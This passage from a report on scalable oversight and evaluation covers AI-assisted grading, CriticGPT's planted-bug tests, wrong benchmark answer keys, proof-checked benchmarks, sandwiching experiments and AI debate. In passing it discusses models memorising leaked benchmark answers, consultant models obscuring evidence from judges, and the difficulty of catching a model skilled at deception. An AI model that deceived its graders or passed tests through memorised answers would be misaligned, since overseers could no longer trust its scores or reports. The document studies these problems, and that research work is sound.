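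It's doubtful that the evidence deserves credit for those two extra points. The new round was open to everyone who had taken part before, so many of the graders had practice, and the unaided ratings in the comparison came from the first round. A later round had a fresh unaided group from the same, now more experienced, pool:

| Ratings used for the 280 sentences | Individual accuracy on them | Total accuracy with routing (majority vote) |
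| --- | --- | --- |
| First round, no help | – | 89.3% |
| Extra round, evidence | 75.1% | 91.3% |
| Later round, no help | 74.1% | 90.3% |
| Later round, evidence | no significant difference from no help | 90.5% |
| Later round, evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 70.0% | 88.9% |

Across all 1,918 sentences, individual unaided graders were now right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. Showing graders evidence no longer improved their accuracy significantly, and the fullest display significantly reduced it. Routing still worked, and even the worst row in the table is above the AI grader's 87.7%.

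Jain and colleagues conclude that complementarity is a "moving target". Within a single project, practice changed which kind of help was useful to graders, and a better AI grader would change which cases people should see. Some of the graders' improvement may come from the better ones returning for more work rather than from learning. Either way, a developer who measures the benefit of AI help only once could end up paying for help that does harm. The developer could detect this by keeping a small group of graders, drawn from the same pool at the same time, who work without help.

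### Planting errors to test graders

The studies above could count corrections because they had gold labels. Where nobody can produce reliable labels, a developer can plant errors and see who finds them, the approach Leike favours. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how he and his colleagues at OpenAI tried this with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques of computer code.

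Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They could run an AI critic on the altered code and were told to use only bugs that the critic missed in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code without help, spending about 50 minutes on each piece. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than these reviewers did. Since the first group had selected bugs that were hard for an AI critic, the test if anything favored people.

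A catch rate by itself can be misleading, because a reviewer who complained about every line would find every bug. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more complaints caught more bugs but also contained more nitpicks and more "hallucinated" bugs that didn't exist. To control this trade-off, they generated 28 critiques for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest value of

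reward model score + b × number of passages criticised

where a larger b favors longer critiques. They didn't know which balance would be best for training a model. Planted bugs don't settle this either, because they measure only what a reviewer misses. Somebody still has to judge whether the reviewer's other complaints are real.

Some contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, often deleting its comments and less often adding their own. They were worse than CriticGPT at finding bugs, but they added signal by rejecting some of its mistakes. The edited critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and contained fewer false alarms, though still more than critiques people wrote alone. For the same number of false alarms, contractors working with CriticGPT found more problems than CriticGPT could alone by adjusting the length of its critiques.

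McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one human grader had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, a second grader rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. Part of this difference is expected, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Some reviewers may also have accepted false complaints, as the graders in the DeepMind study accepted false verdicts.

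Planted errors also differ from the ones models make on their own. The planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find than a comparison set of real ChatGPT bugs. But human graders had already caught all the real bugs in that set, so those were bound to be easier for people to find. We can't learn much from either set about mistakes that people wouldn't think of, which matter most once a model is better than its graders.

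OpenAI has since moved from helping contractors write critiques to having a model routinely review code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that AI systems now produce more code than people can thoroughly check. According to Trębacz's talk of the same name, the AI reviewer examines every code change proposed inside the company, and 80% of the reactions to its comments are positive. She also warns that developers may rely on it too much. The reactions don't measure this, because developers can't react to comments the reviewer failed to make. A better test would be to plant bugs that the AI reviewer misses and compare how often developers catch them with and without its review.

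## What does a saturated benchmark say about the people who wrote it?

An answer key is also a set of human judgments, reused for every new model. A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer separate the strongest models. This can be because the models have mastered the task, because the answers leaked into their training data, or because the remaining "failures" are questions where the key is wrong.

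A model that has mastered the task scores close to 100% and does about as well on new questions of the same kind, while a model that has memorised leaked answers does worse on them. If the answer key is wrong, strong models level off below 100%, fail the same questions, and often agree on a different answer. Only wrong keys are direct evidence that human judgment has become the limit. Even then, the people who wrote the key might do better with more time, or once somebody points out the mistake.

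### When a strong model contradicts the key

Suppose a share e of the keys is wrong and a model answers a share a of the questions correctly. If the model never happens to repeat the key's mistakes, it contradicts every wrong key, and it also contradicts the right keys on the questions it gets wrong. The share of its apparent failures that are really errors in the key is

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

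The table uses a key with 5% errors.

| Model's real accuracy | Score against the key | Apparent failures where the key is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 48% | 10% |
| 80% | 76% | 21% |
| 95% | 90% | 51% |
| 99% | 94% | 84% |

So a key can be good enough for years and then become the main cause of "failures", simply because the models have improved.

Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder looked for such errors in the multiple-choice exam MMLU. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 of its questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, which differed from the key's. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these disputes. The key was wrong in all of them, and the models' answer was right in 61. One question was about what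 happens to US net exports and GDP when an American buys a Chinese-made entertainment system. The key's answer was that both fall, while the models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same.

Unanimous disagreement with the key missed many other errors. An earlier expert review had found 85 wrong keys among these questions, and the models all agreed on a different answer for only 34 of them. On the other 51, the models disagreed with each other or at least one gave the key's wrong answer. MMLU has been public for years, so some models may have memorised its mistakes.

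Models can also agree on a wrong answer, especially when the question is hard. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared eight AI answers per medical question. When all eight agreed, they contradicted the answer key 13% of the time on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 79% of the time on the much harder MedXpertQA. Some of those keys may be wrong too, but probably not enough to explain all of the 79%. One way to tell a wrong consensus from a right one is to show the models evidence against their answer and ask again. They abandoned a wrong consensus 14% to 27% of the time, depending on the benchmark, and a right one only 3% to 6% of the time, so the test helps a little but misses most wrong answers.

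*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) therefore treats unanimous disagreement only as a reason to check a question. In a set of 1,500 questions about images, it found 134 where every readable model answer was the same and contradicted the key. But when two models were both wrong according to the key, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with about 26% if their errors were unrelated. (Wrong keys could themselves cause some of this overlap, since two models that are both right also agree.)

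Errors in an answer key usually affect scores more than rankings. In *From Small to Large* (2026), all 12 models missed 107 of 3,076 medical questions, and a review judged the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous on 65 of those. These errors lower every model's score equally. The review also flagged 60 of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed, and these could have changed the order. But removing all 125 flagged questions left the ranking of the 12 models unchanged. Rankings are more likely to change when some models repeat the key's mistakes more often than others. A weak AI grader can reverse rankings in the same way.

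### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source Python projects. The model gets the bug report and the code from before the fix. It passes if its new code passes hidden tests taken from the change that originally fixed the bug. OpenAI created this version in 2024 because many problems in the original benchmark had unfair tests or vague descriptions (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, OpenAI, 2026). Three expert software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

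By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI then audited the 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked any issue they found. The reviewers judged about 82 of the problems (59.4%) to be seriously flawed.

About 49 of these had tests that were too narrow and rejected correct code. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Another 26 or so had tests that were too wide. One problem describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also check the fixes for two others. The remaining 7 had other flaws.

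If nobody could pass the flawed problems honestly, a perfect programmer would solve 418 of the 500 and score about 84%. The top score of 80.9% was just below that, which suggests that few fair problems were left for models to solve.

This ceiling is rough, though, because OpenAI described the flawed problems as extremely difficult or impossible, and a model can sometimes solve one by guessing a function's name or fixing a related bug without being asked. The audit also covered only problems that o3 often failed. Some of the other 362 may have tests that accept wrong code, which would raise scores.

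Leaked answers also raise benchmark scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning included details of when a later version of the software had introduced it. With the right prompts, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce from memory the original fix or the exact wording of some problems.

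The same score can therefore mean different things. A model with 80.9% has solved about 405 problems. That is 97% of the fair problems if none of the 405 were flawed, but only 89% if 31 of them were flawed problems that it passed from memory.

Later models scored well above the ceiling. In June 2026, Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, listed Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 88.6%. A score of 95% means only 25 failures, so Fable 5 must have passed at least 57 of the 82 problems that the engineers called flawed. It may have memorized the fixes or become good at guessing what the original developers wanted. The engineers may also have been too pessimistic about some problems. The score alone doesn't show which of these explanations apply, and OpenAI had already stopped reporting it.

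The developers wrote the tests to check their own fixes, not to grade other people's. The three original reviewers missed many of the flaws in 2024, which limited the benchmark. Other engineers found them in 2026, when each problem had more reviewers, who could use a model's repeated failures to see which problems to look at. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that software engineers can no longer judge the models' code.

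### FrontierMath

FrontierMath was intended as an exam, and the people who wrote it were much better qualified to do so than most people who write benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, expert mathematicians wrote and vetted hundreds of original problems. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. A program checks the model's final answer, which is often a whole number or a formula.

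Other mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, also had a random sample reviewed a second time, and those reviewers found errors in about 1 problem in 20.

The true error rate was far higher. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid but would release new scores only after a thorough human review. The corrected version, released on June 12, changed 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 12 in Tier 4, and dropped another 5 and 7, respectively. In total, 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%, were changed or dropped.

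The second reviews may have found so few of these errors because the errors are, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts it, "small but critical". For example, a factor of two dropped on page six of a derivation changes the final answer but is easy to overlook, particularly for a reviewer who is following the author's solution. Catching it may require solving the problem again from scratch, which is a lot to ask of a reviewer if it takes days, whereas a model can attempt every problem many times.

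The errors hid progress well before anyone would have called the benchmark saturated. If all of them made the expected answer wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 57% on the old Tiers 1 to 3 and 62% on the old Tier 4. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 40.7% and 31.3% in December 2025. On the same assumption, it was solving about 71% of the error-free problems in the lower tiers and half of those in Tier 4. Readers of the published scores would have thought that models still failed most of the benchmark.

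All scores rose on the corrected version, while the ranking of models stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 got 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on Tier 4 for the model of that name, the score for missing one problem.

Tier 4 of FrontierMath is now saturated again, this time probably because models can solve its problems. Leakage is a possible concern, because OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. But OpenAI's access can't explain Fable 5's score of 88%, since Anthropic built that model, and GPT-6 Astra has also solved problems that had no known answer to leak.

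Scores near 90% from Anthropic's model and 98% from OpenAI's make it unlikely that the human reviewers often accepted false error flags from the AI, as the graders in the fact-checking studies deferred to AI verdicts. Accepting a false flag would have made the corrected answer wrong, and strong models working independently would be unlikely to reach the same wrong number or formula. The scores can't rule out errors that the models and the AI reviewer share.

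### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions from many academic fields. In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, worked with experts to check its text-only chemistry and biology questions. They found that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of those questions, with a margin of error of 3.7 points.

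For example, one question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The answer in the key is oganesson. Physicists have made only five atoms of it, it is probably a solid, and published figures for the noble gases on Earth don't include it.

FutureHouse blamed the way the exam's organisers collected questions. People who submitted a question had to show that leading models got it wrong. Reviewers didn't have to fully verify the reasoning behind an answer if this would take more than five minutes.

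The formula from the start of this section shows how much such a filter can raise the error rate. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have wrong keys and the models can answer 80% of the questions. The filter discards most of the sound questions, because the models get them right, but keeps nearly all those with wrong keys. Errors then make up 21% of what remains. With models that can answer 95%, they make up 51%. So selecting questions that models are marked as failing gets riskier as the models improve, and reviewers have to be more careful to keep the error rate constant.

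Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the exam, responded with another review of biology, chemistry and health questions. Its experts disagreed with the answer key on about 18% of them. Counting every question that at least one expert disputed raises the figure to 25%, close to FutureHouse's. Scale AI considers this level of disagreement normal for difficult expert questions, and points out that physicians often disagree about complex cases.

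That is a fair reply to the claim that 29% of the answers are wrong, since a conflicting paper can itself be mistaken. But it is a weaker defence of the exam, because the organisers asked for questions with one indisputable answer. If experts disagree about 18% of the official answers, a model that scores 85% on these questions isn't clearly worse than one that scores 95%. Neither review covers the exam's questions in other fields, such as mathematics.

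### Ruling on one alleged error at a time

In the FrontierMath audit, people were much better at confirming an error than at finding one. Marro and colleagues built a method around this difference, critique-resilient benchmarking, and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The method has no answer key and counts an answer as correct if no other model can convincingly show that it is wrong.

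The method needs tasks where a critic can prove an error by pointing to something small. Checking a 50-page proof may take weeks, but if a critic objects that one step doesn't follow from the previous one, a person can often settle that quickly. In mathematics, the procedure works like this:

1. A model writes a question and its own answer to it.
2. All the other models try to find fault with both. If a judge upholds any objection, the question is dropped.
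3. Another model answers the question.
4. The model that wrote the question either accepts the answer or names a specific error in it. It can also object that the answer skips steps that nobody could check.
5. The two models may debate the objection. The models not involved then vote on it, and if they aren't unanimous, a person decides.

Marro and colleagues ran this with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, on 44 areas of mathematics. That gave 352 questions and 2,464 answers. The human adjudicators had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science and could use any tool, including language models. They spent about 90 hours in total, or roughly two minutes per answer.

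A statistical model turns the results into scores:

P(answer survives) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β − θ))

Here β is the strength of the answering model and θ is the difficulty of the question. The method estimates both from the record of wins and losses, so nobody has to decide beforehand which questions are hard. If β and θ are equal, the answer has a 50% chance of surviving, and if β is higher by 1, the chance is 73%.

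The resulting scores had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with the models' results on three ordinary mathematics competitions. They also predicted 92% of outcomes on questions left out of the calculation, compared with 65% for a simple base rate. So the method measures something like mathematical ability, at least across models as different as these.

It's harder to know whether the method would still work if the models were far more capable than the adjudicators. Marro and colleagues tested this by letting weak models adjudicate. Even with GPT-3.5 adjudicating, the ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.98. This is encouraging, because GPT-3.5 was by far the worst of the eight models at answering the questions. But many outcomes never needed a ruling, so a bad adjudicator may have had little chance to change the ranking. The human rulings used for comparison may also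 have relied partly on language models.

A bigger limitation is that an answer can survive because no critic noticed the error. Marro and colleagues looked for contradictions between pairs of surviving answers to the same question, since at least one answer in a contradictory pair must be wrong. They found contradictions in 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%). The rate was 14% to 18% for pairs involving GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs between the strongest models. They suggest that the method therefore misses fewer errors as models improve. That may be true, but this check can't detect errors that the models share, and neither can the human adjudicators, who see only the disputes that the models raise.

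### Letting a proof checker grade

In some parts of mathematics, a computer can check the whole answer. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write proofs precisely enough for a small program, called the kernel, to verify every step. The kernel doesn't need a reference answer, so a benchmark can use problems that nobody has solved.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) does this with 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all of which were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per problem. A separate program checks that the model has proved exactly the required statement, without changing any definitions the statement depends on or assuming anything beyond Lean's standard axioms.

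GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems in the official run of FrontierMath Erdős, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 5 with larger budgets and repeated attempts. By October 29, people and AI systems together had solved 17, many of them in OpenAI's release of mathematical results that month, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Experts did not have to grade the benchmark's proofs, and an incorrect answer key could not have lowered the scores.

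Some human judgment remains, mainly in translating the problem into Lean. If the translation is wrong, a proof can be valid without solving the original problem. Adamczewski and Bloom took the translations of 50 conjectures from an existing public library. AI translated the other 18, and Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős's problems, checked each one. Epoch AI acknowledged that these could contain errors and looked for more expert reviewers.

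A translation can also be faithful to one reading of an ambiguous problem. Erdős's problem 741 concerns the "density" of certain sets of numbers, which has several technical meanings. In an earlier project, an AI system disproved the conjecture for one meaning and proved it for another, and a third version is still open. Lean can verify both results but can't determine which meaning Erdős intended.

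Still, this is a far smaller job than grading. The reviewer checks a short statement once, and it can then be used for every model and every proof, however long. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, and 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer noted in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. That comparison is most of the work people still have to do to check that those results are correct. In manuscripts without a formal proof, a person has to check every step. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

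Requiring formal proofs can make models look worse than they are. A model may find a correct argument, but the money may run out before it finishes translating the argument into Lean, especially if the argument relies on known theorems that nobody has translated yet. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem was 18 pages long in ordinary mathematical language, and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

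The alternative is to have mathematicians read the proofs. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research problems with unpublished solutions, brought thirty experts together for two days in October to grade five AI systems on ten problems. The best system solved nine. The reviewers also judged things Lean doesn't check, such as citations and writing. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems, but only four of its solutions cited earlier work adequately, and the reviewers found the writing generally weak. People have to do this grading again for every new system, while a Lean statement can be reused.

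### Tasks that allow neither

A proof checker needs a success condition that someone can state exactly, and critique-resilient benchmarking needs errors that a critic can prove by pointing to them. A critic can't point to a single line that proves a poem is bad, or that a reply to someone in distress was cold. Marro and colleagues warn against extending critique-resilient benchmarking, their method, to tasks where correctness is a matter of opinion, such as ethical reasoning, creative writing and policy analysis.

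In much professional work, some flaws are easy to confirm and others take judgment. A critic can show that a legal brief cites a case that doesn't exist or that a spreadsheet adds up the wrong column, and a person can confirm this in a minute. But a brief with no such mistakes can still be unpersuasive. Similarly, anyone can verify that a treatment plan omits a kidney test, but whether the patient needed one is a medical judgment. Most of the severe errors in the AI treatment plans that physicians evaluated were omissions.

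After giving up on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark with automatic tests. It also described GDPval's approach, which uses private tasks and human graders, as expensive but increasingly necessary. Private tasks reduce the risk of leaks, but the graders still often disagree with each other, and there is no answer key to audit when a model and a grader disagree.

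## What do sandwiching experiments measure?

Sandwiching experiments test scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people supervise models more capable than themselves, usually with AI help. People who know less than a model try to supervise it, and experts who know more than the model check how well the first group did. The name refers to the model's ability, which lies between that of the two groups. Developers can use these experiments to prepare for tasks that nobody can check.

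### Non-experts below the model, experts above it

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed the design in 2021. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned it into a protocol and ran a first test at Anthropic. Their example, taken from Cotra, is medical advice. A language model was trained on more medical research than any clinician has read, but also on outdated research and uninformed posts, so it may not give the best advice it could. The experiment would test whether people without medical training can get the model to give only sound advice, without asking a clinician or consulting the medical literature.

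In the inner loop, the non-experts question, prompt or train the model until they are convinced that it does the task well. The experts examine the result only after this loop ends, and compare it with what the model does under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers use the experts' findings to revise the method of oversight and try again. They hope to find a method that works on the first attempt, because nobody could run the outer loop for a model that is better than every expert.

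The experts must stay out of the inner loop. Training the model on their labels might well improve its advice, but it wouldn't show that anyone could manage without them.

The result can be expressed as the share of the gap to expert supervision that a method closes:

share closed = (score with the method − baseline score) / (score under expert supervision − baseline score)

Non-experts can match the model's accuracy by accepting every answer it gives. If the model alone is more accurate than the non-experts alone, its accuracy is therefore the baseline for non-experts working with the model. The amount by which they exceed that baseline is the signal the human graders add.

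### The first test

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by letting participants only chat with the model, not train it, and by using existing answer keys in place of experts. The tasks were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, too little to read the story, but the model had the full text.

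Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions with help from a 52-billion-parameter chat model, then another 100 without it.

| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, vote weighted by confidence | 78% | 86% |
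| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

With the best-prompted model as the baseline, individuals who used the model closed 40% of the gap on MMLU and 37% on QuALITY, while the weighted votes closed 51% and 72%. If we used people alone as the baseline, the individuals would seem to have closed 55% and 63%, but part of that gain could come from copying the model's answers.

These shares are rough because the expert score for MMLU is a guess at what a committee of specialists would achieve, and the one for QuALITY comes from people without a time limit. With only 100 questions, the weighted votes also have a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The gain over the model is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

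The results exclude one of the five participants on each of the two tasks. These two people scored 84% and 89% without help, well above the model, so they didn't meet the experiment's requirement that participants do worse than the model on their own. A developer hiring graders would want exactly these people. Excluding them was reasonable for the experiment, but Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that doing so makes it harder to see cases where the model's help fails.

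Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which is a more serious departure from Cotra's design. They seem to have learned little from this, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work. But they could see from the answers which ways of questioning the model worked, and people supervising a superhuman model would have to find that out without an answer key.

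Even with this feedback, the participants were overconfident. Their weighted vote had the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, but it was right on 81% of those.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

To catch the model's mistakes, participants said they asked it for separate facts before asking for an answer, asked it in a new conversation whether each option was true or false, and requested quotations from the story. If these methods produced the gains, they might keep working as models improve.

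Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suggest a less encouraging explanation for part of the result. A participant could simply answer the questions they knew and accept the model's answer to the others. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions, and the model is right on a share m of the rest. The accuracy of the pair is then

k + (1 − k)m

If m is also the model's accuracy overall, the pair beats the model by k(1 − m).

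On four-option questions, a person who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 57%, as the participants did on MMLU. If that person instead takes the model's answer whenever they don't know, they would score 76% with the model's direct answers and 80% with its best-prompted ones. The real participants scored 75% with the model's help, so deferring could account for the whole gain even if nobody caught a model mistake. This calculation is optimistic about deferring, because it assumes that people always know whether they know the answer and that the model does as well on the questions they can't answer as on the others.

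This advantage shrinks as models improve. With k at 43%, the pair beats a 66% accurate model by 15 points, but a 95% accurate one by only 2. If the model can already answer every question the person can, the pair has no advantage.

Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of the strategy in the original conversations. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they were right and 5.6 when they were wrong. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. You would expect this if people answered quickly when they knew the answer or trusted the model. But hard questions would lead to longer conversations and more mistakes even if cross-examination helped. On QuALITY, where readers could check a quotation against the story, conversation length had no clear relationship with accuracy. The evidence therefore supports the paper's claim that people's own knowledge "likely contributed"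 to the earlier result, but not that it explains most of it.

### Questions that people can't answer themselves

For their own experiments, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that most people would know little about. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two options, and the model's direct answer was right 75% of the time. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

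In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after chatting with an OpenAI model from 2023. The instructions recommended the questioning strategies from the earlier experiment. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but participants would have scored 75% by always deferring to the model, and the difference was statistically significant.

In the published counts, the model's direct answer was wrong in 192 cases, and participants got 72 of those right. The model was right in the other 576, but participants got about 100 of those wrong, so they got fewer cases right overall than the model did.

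Even the 72 successes overstate how well people caught errors. In 20 of them, the model switched to the correct answer during the chat and argued for it. In 40, the participant found a contradiction, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. Those 40 cases are the best evidence of real oversight, but they are only a fifth of the model's errors. Recchia and colleagues also warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

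Half of the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each option. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, which wasn't a reliable improvement overall. They did better when the model's direct answer was wrong, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs replication.

The study also tested whether a model could learn from the participants' questioning. The researchers showed the model one of a participant's conversations, told it to imitate that person's strategy, and gave it 72 new questions. The best strategy raised the model's accuracy from 75% to 84.9%, just short of the target of 10 percentage points. The participant who used it had held especially long conversations, so the improvement may have come from giving the model more steps in which to reconsider its answer, which a developer can do without a person.

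### Research that makes people surer of a wrong answer

The second study gave people much better conditions. Its 106 freelance participants each answered 48 questions over several weeks, for at least $17.50 per question. They saw GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of the participants also received six questions, written by GPT-4, that they could look up to check its answer.

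Participants who had the research questions were right 73% of the time, and those without them were right 74%. They would again have scored 75% by deferring to GPT-4. The project spent about $89,000 in base pay on more than 5,000 carefully researched judgments, which were no more accurate than the answers participants were given to check. The research questions may not have been good enough, since experts thought only about 40% of them would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

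On average, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. This was true even of participants who could earn an extra $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favor information that supports one's existing beliefs. An AI answer usually contains several true statements, and someone who verifies one may become more confident in the conclusion, even if the mistake is elsewhere in the answer.

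Some of the effect may instead come from false claims on the web that mislead both the model and the person. To separate the two explanations, a developer could check whether people who had seen the model's choice were more confident in the same wrong answers than people who hadn't.

Ten other participants did their research without seeing an AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied far more. Two got 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study, while two others got 50% and 58%. Seeing GPT-4's answer may have helped the weakest participants and held back the strongest, but the evidence is weak because the group was small and not randomly assigned.

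If it holds up, it matters for how developers collect judgments. People who work without seeing the model's answer may be no more accurate, but their errors should overlap less with the model's. If the errors were fully independent, the model's answer would be right 89% of the time when the person agreed with it and 53% when they disagreed. That information is lost if the person mostly repeats the model's answer.

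### Debate with a hidden text

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides which answer is right. Researchers hope that refuting a lie is easier than defending one. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions.

The early experiments with human judges were encouraging. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) used human debaters who had read a QuALITY story, while the judges saw only the arguments and short quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate similar questions. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate.

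In these experiments, the debaters' only guaranteed advantage over the judge was access to the text. A debater could remove that advantage by quoting the right passage, which the judge could understand as well as the debater did. If one debater hid an inconvenient sentence, the other could reveal it, but a consultant has no opponent to do this. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' errors in the human consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

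A model that reasons better than its judge has a different kind of advantage. If the answer depends on a proof the judge can't follow, quotations won't make up for that. The early results show that debate helps people find evidence they can understand, which is useful for grading a summary of a long document, but they provide less evidence about grading work beyond the judge's ability.

### Comparing debate with a model that picks its own answer

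The usual consultancy baseline is also easy to beat. Researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who defers to it will be right only 50% of the time. A developer's model chooses its own answer and may be right far more often.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half held sceptical ones. GPT-4o, which had access to reference sources, argued both sides in the debates and one assigned side in the consultancies. Participants' accuracy rose from 63% to 70% with debate and fell slightly, from 61% to 60%, with consultancy.

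The reported counts make it possible to split the consultancy result. Judges ended up right in 84% of the sessions where the consultant argued for the truth and in 37% of those where it didn't. If q is the share of sessions in which the consultant is right, the judges' expected accuracy is

0.84q + 0.37(1 − q)

This comes to 60% when q is 0.5, and matches the 70% for debate when q is about 0.7. So if GPT-4o had been right on at least 70% of the claims and had argued for its own answers, debate might have had no advantage. The calculation assumes that judges would respond to the arguments as before. If they knew the consultant was usually right, they would probably trust it more, which would make consultancy even harder for debate to beat.

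Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published test in which an oversight method with human judges had beaten a modern frontier model arguing for its preferred answer.

A larger debate study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), tested how models do when asked directly, but didn't include that comparison. The study collected 507 human judgments on ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. It selected participants so that about half started with a false general belief about the subject. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and neither debater had a hidden text.

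Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, a statistically significant improvement, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 51% before and 49% after. But each question had only two options, and with roughly 90 people in the debate group, a final score of 58% isn't clearly better than guessing. The low starting point is partly due to how the researchers chose the participants.

Five commercial models, chosen as weaker judges than Opus 4.5, scored between 85% and 93% on these questions without a debate. A person who deferred to any of them would have beaten the average human judge by more than 25 points. As Carro and colleagues point out, the facts were probably in the models' training data, so the comparison measures the models' knowledge more than their ability to judge arguments. Still, a developer who wanted correct labels for these questions would do better to ask a model than to have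 people judge a debate.

The study did find useful information in the human judgments. Among judges who read a debate, the 28% who were at least 85% confident afterwards were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. Combining independent judgments in a vote weighted by confidence gave 65% accuracy. Letting judges discuss the debate didn't improve their accuracy, so a developer could skip this step.

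The expert layer of this sandwiching experiment is weak, however, because the researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves and no experts in the subjects checked them.

### When the non-expert is the authority

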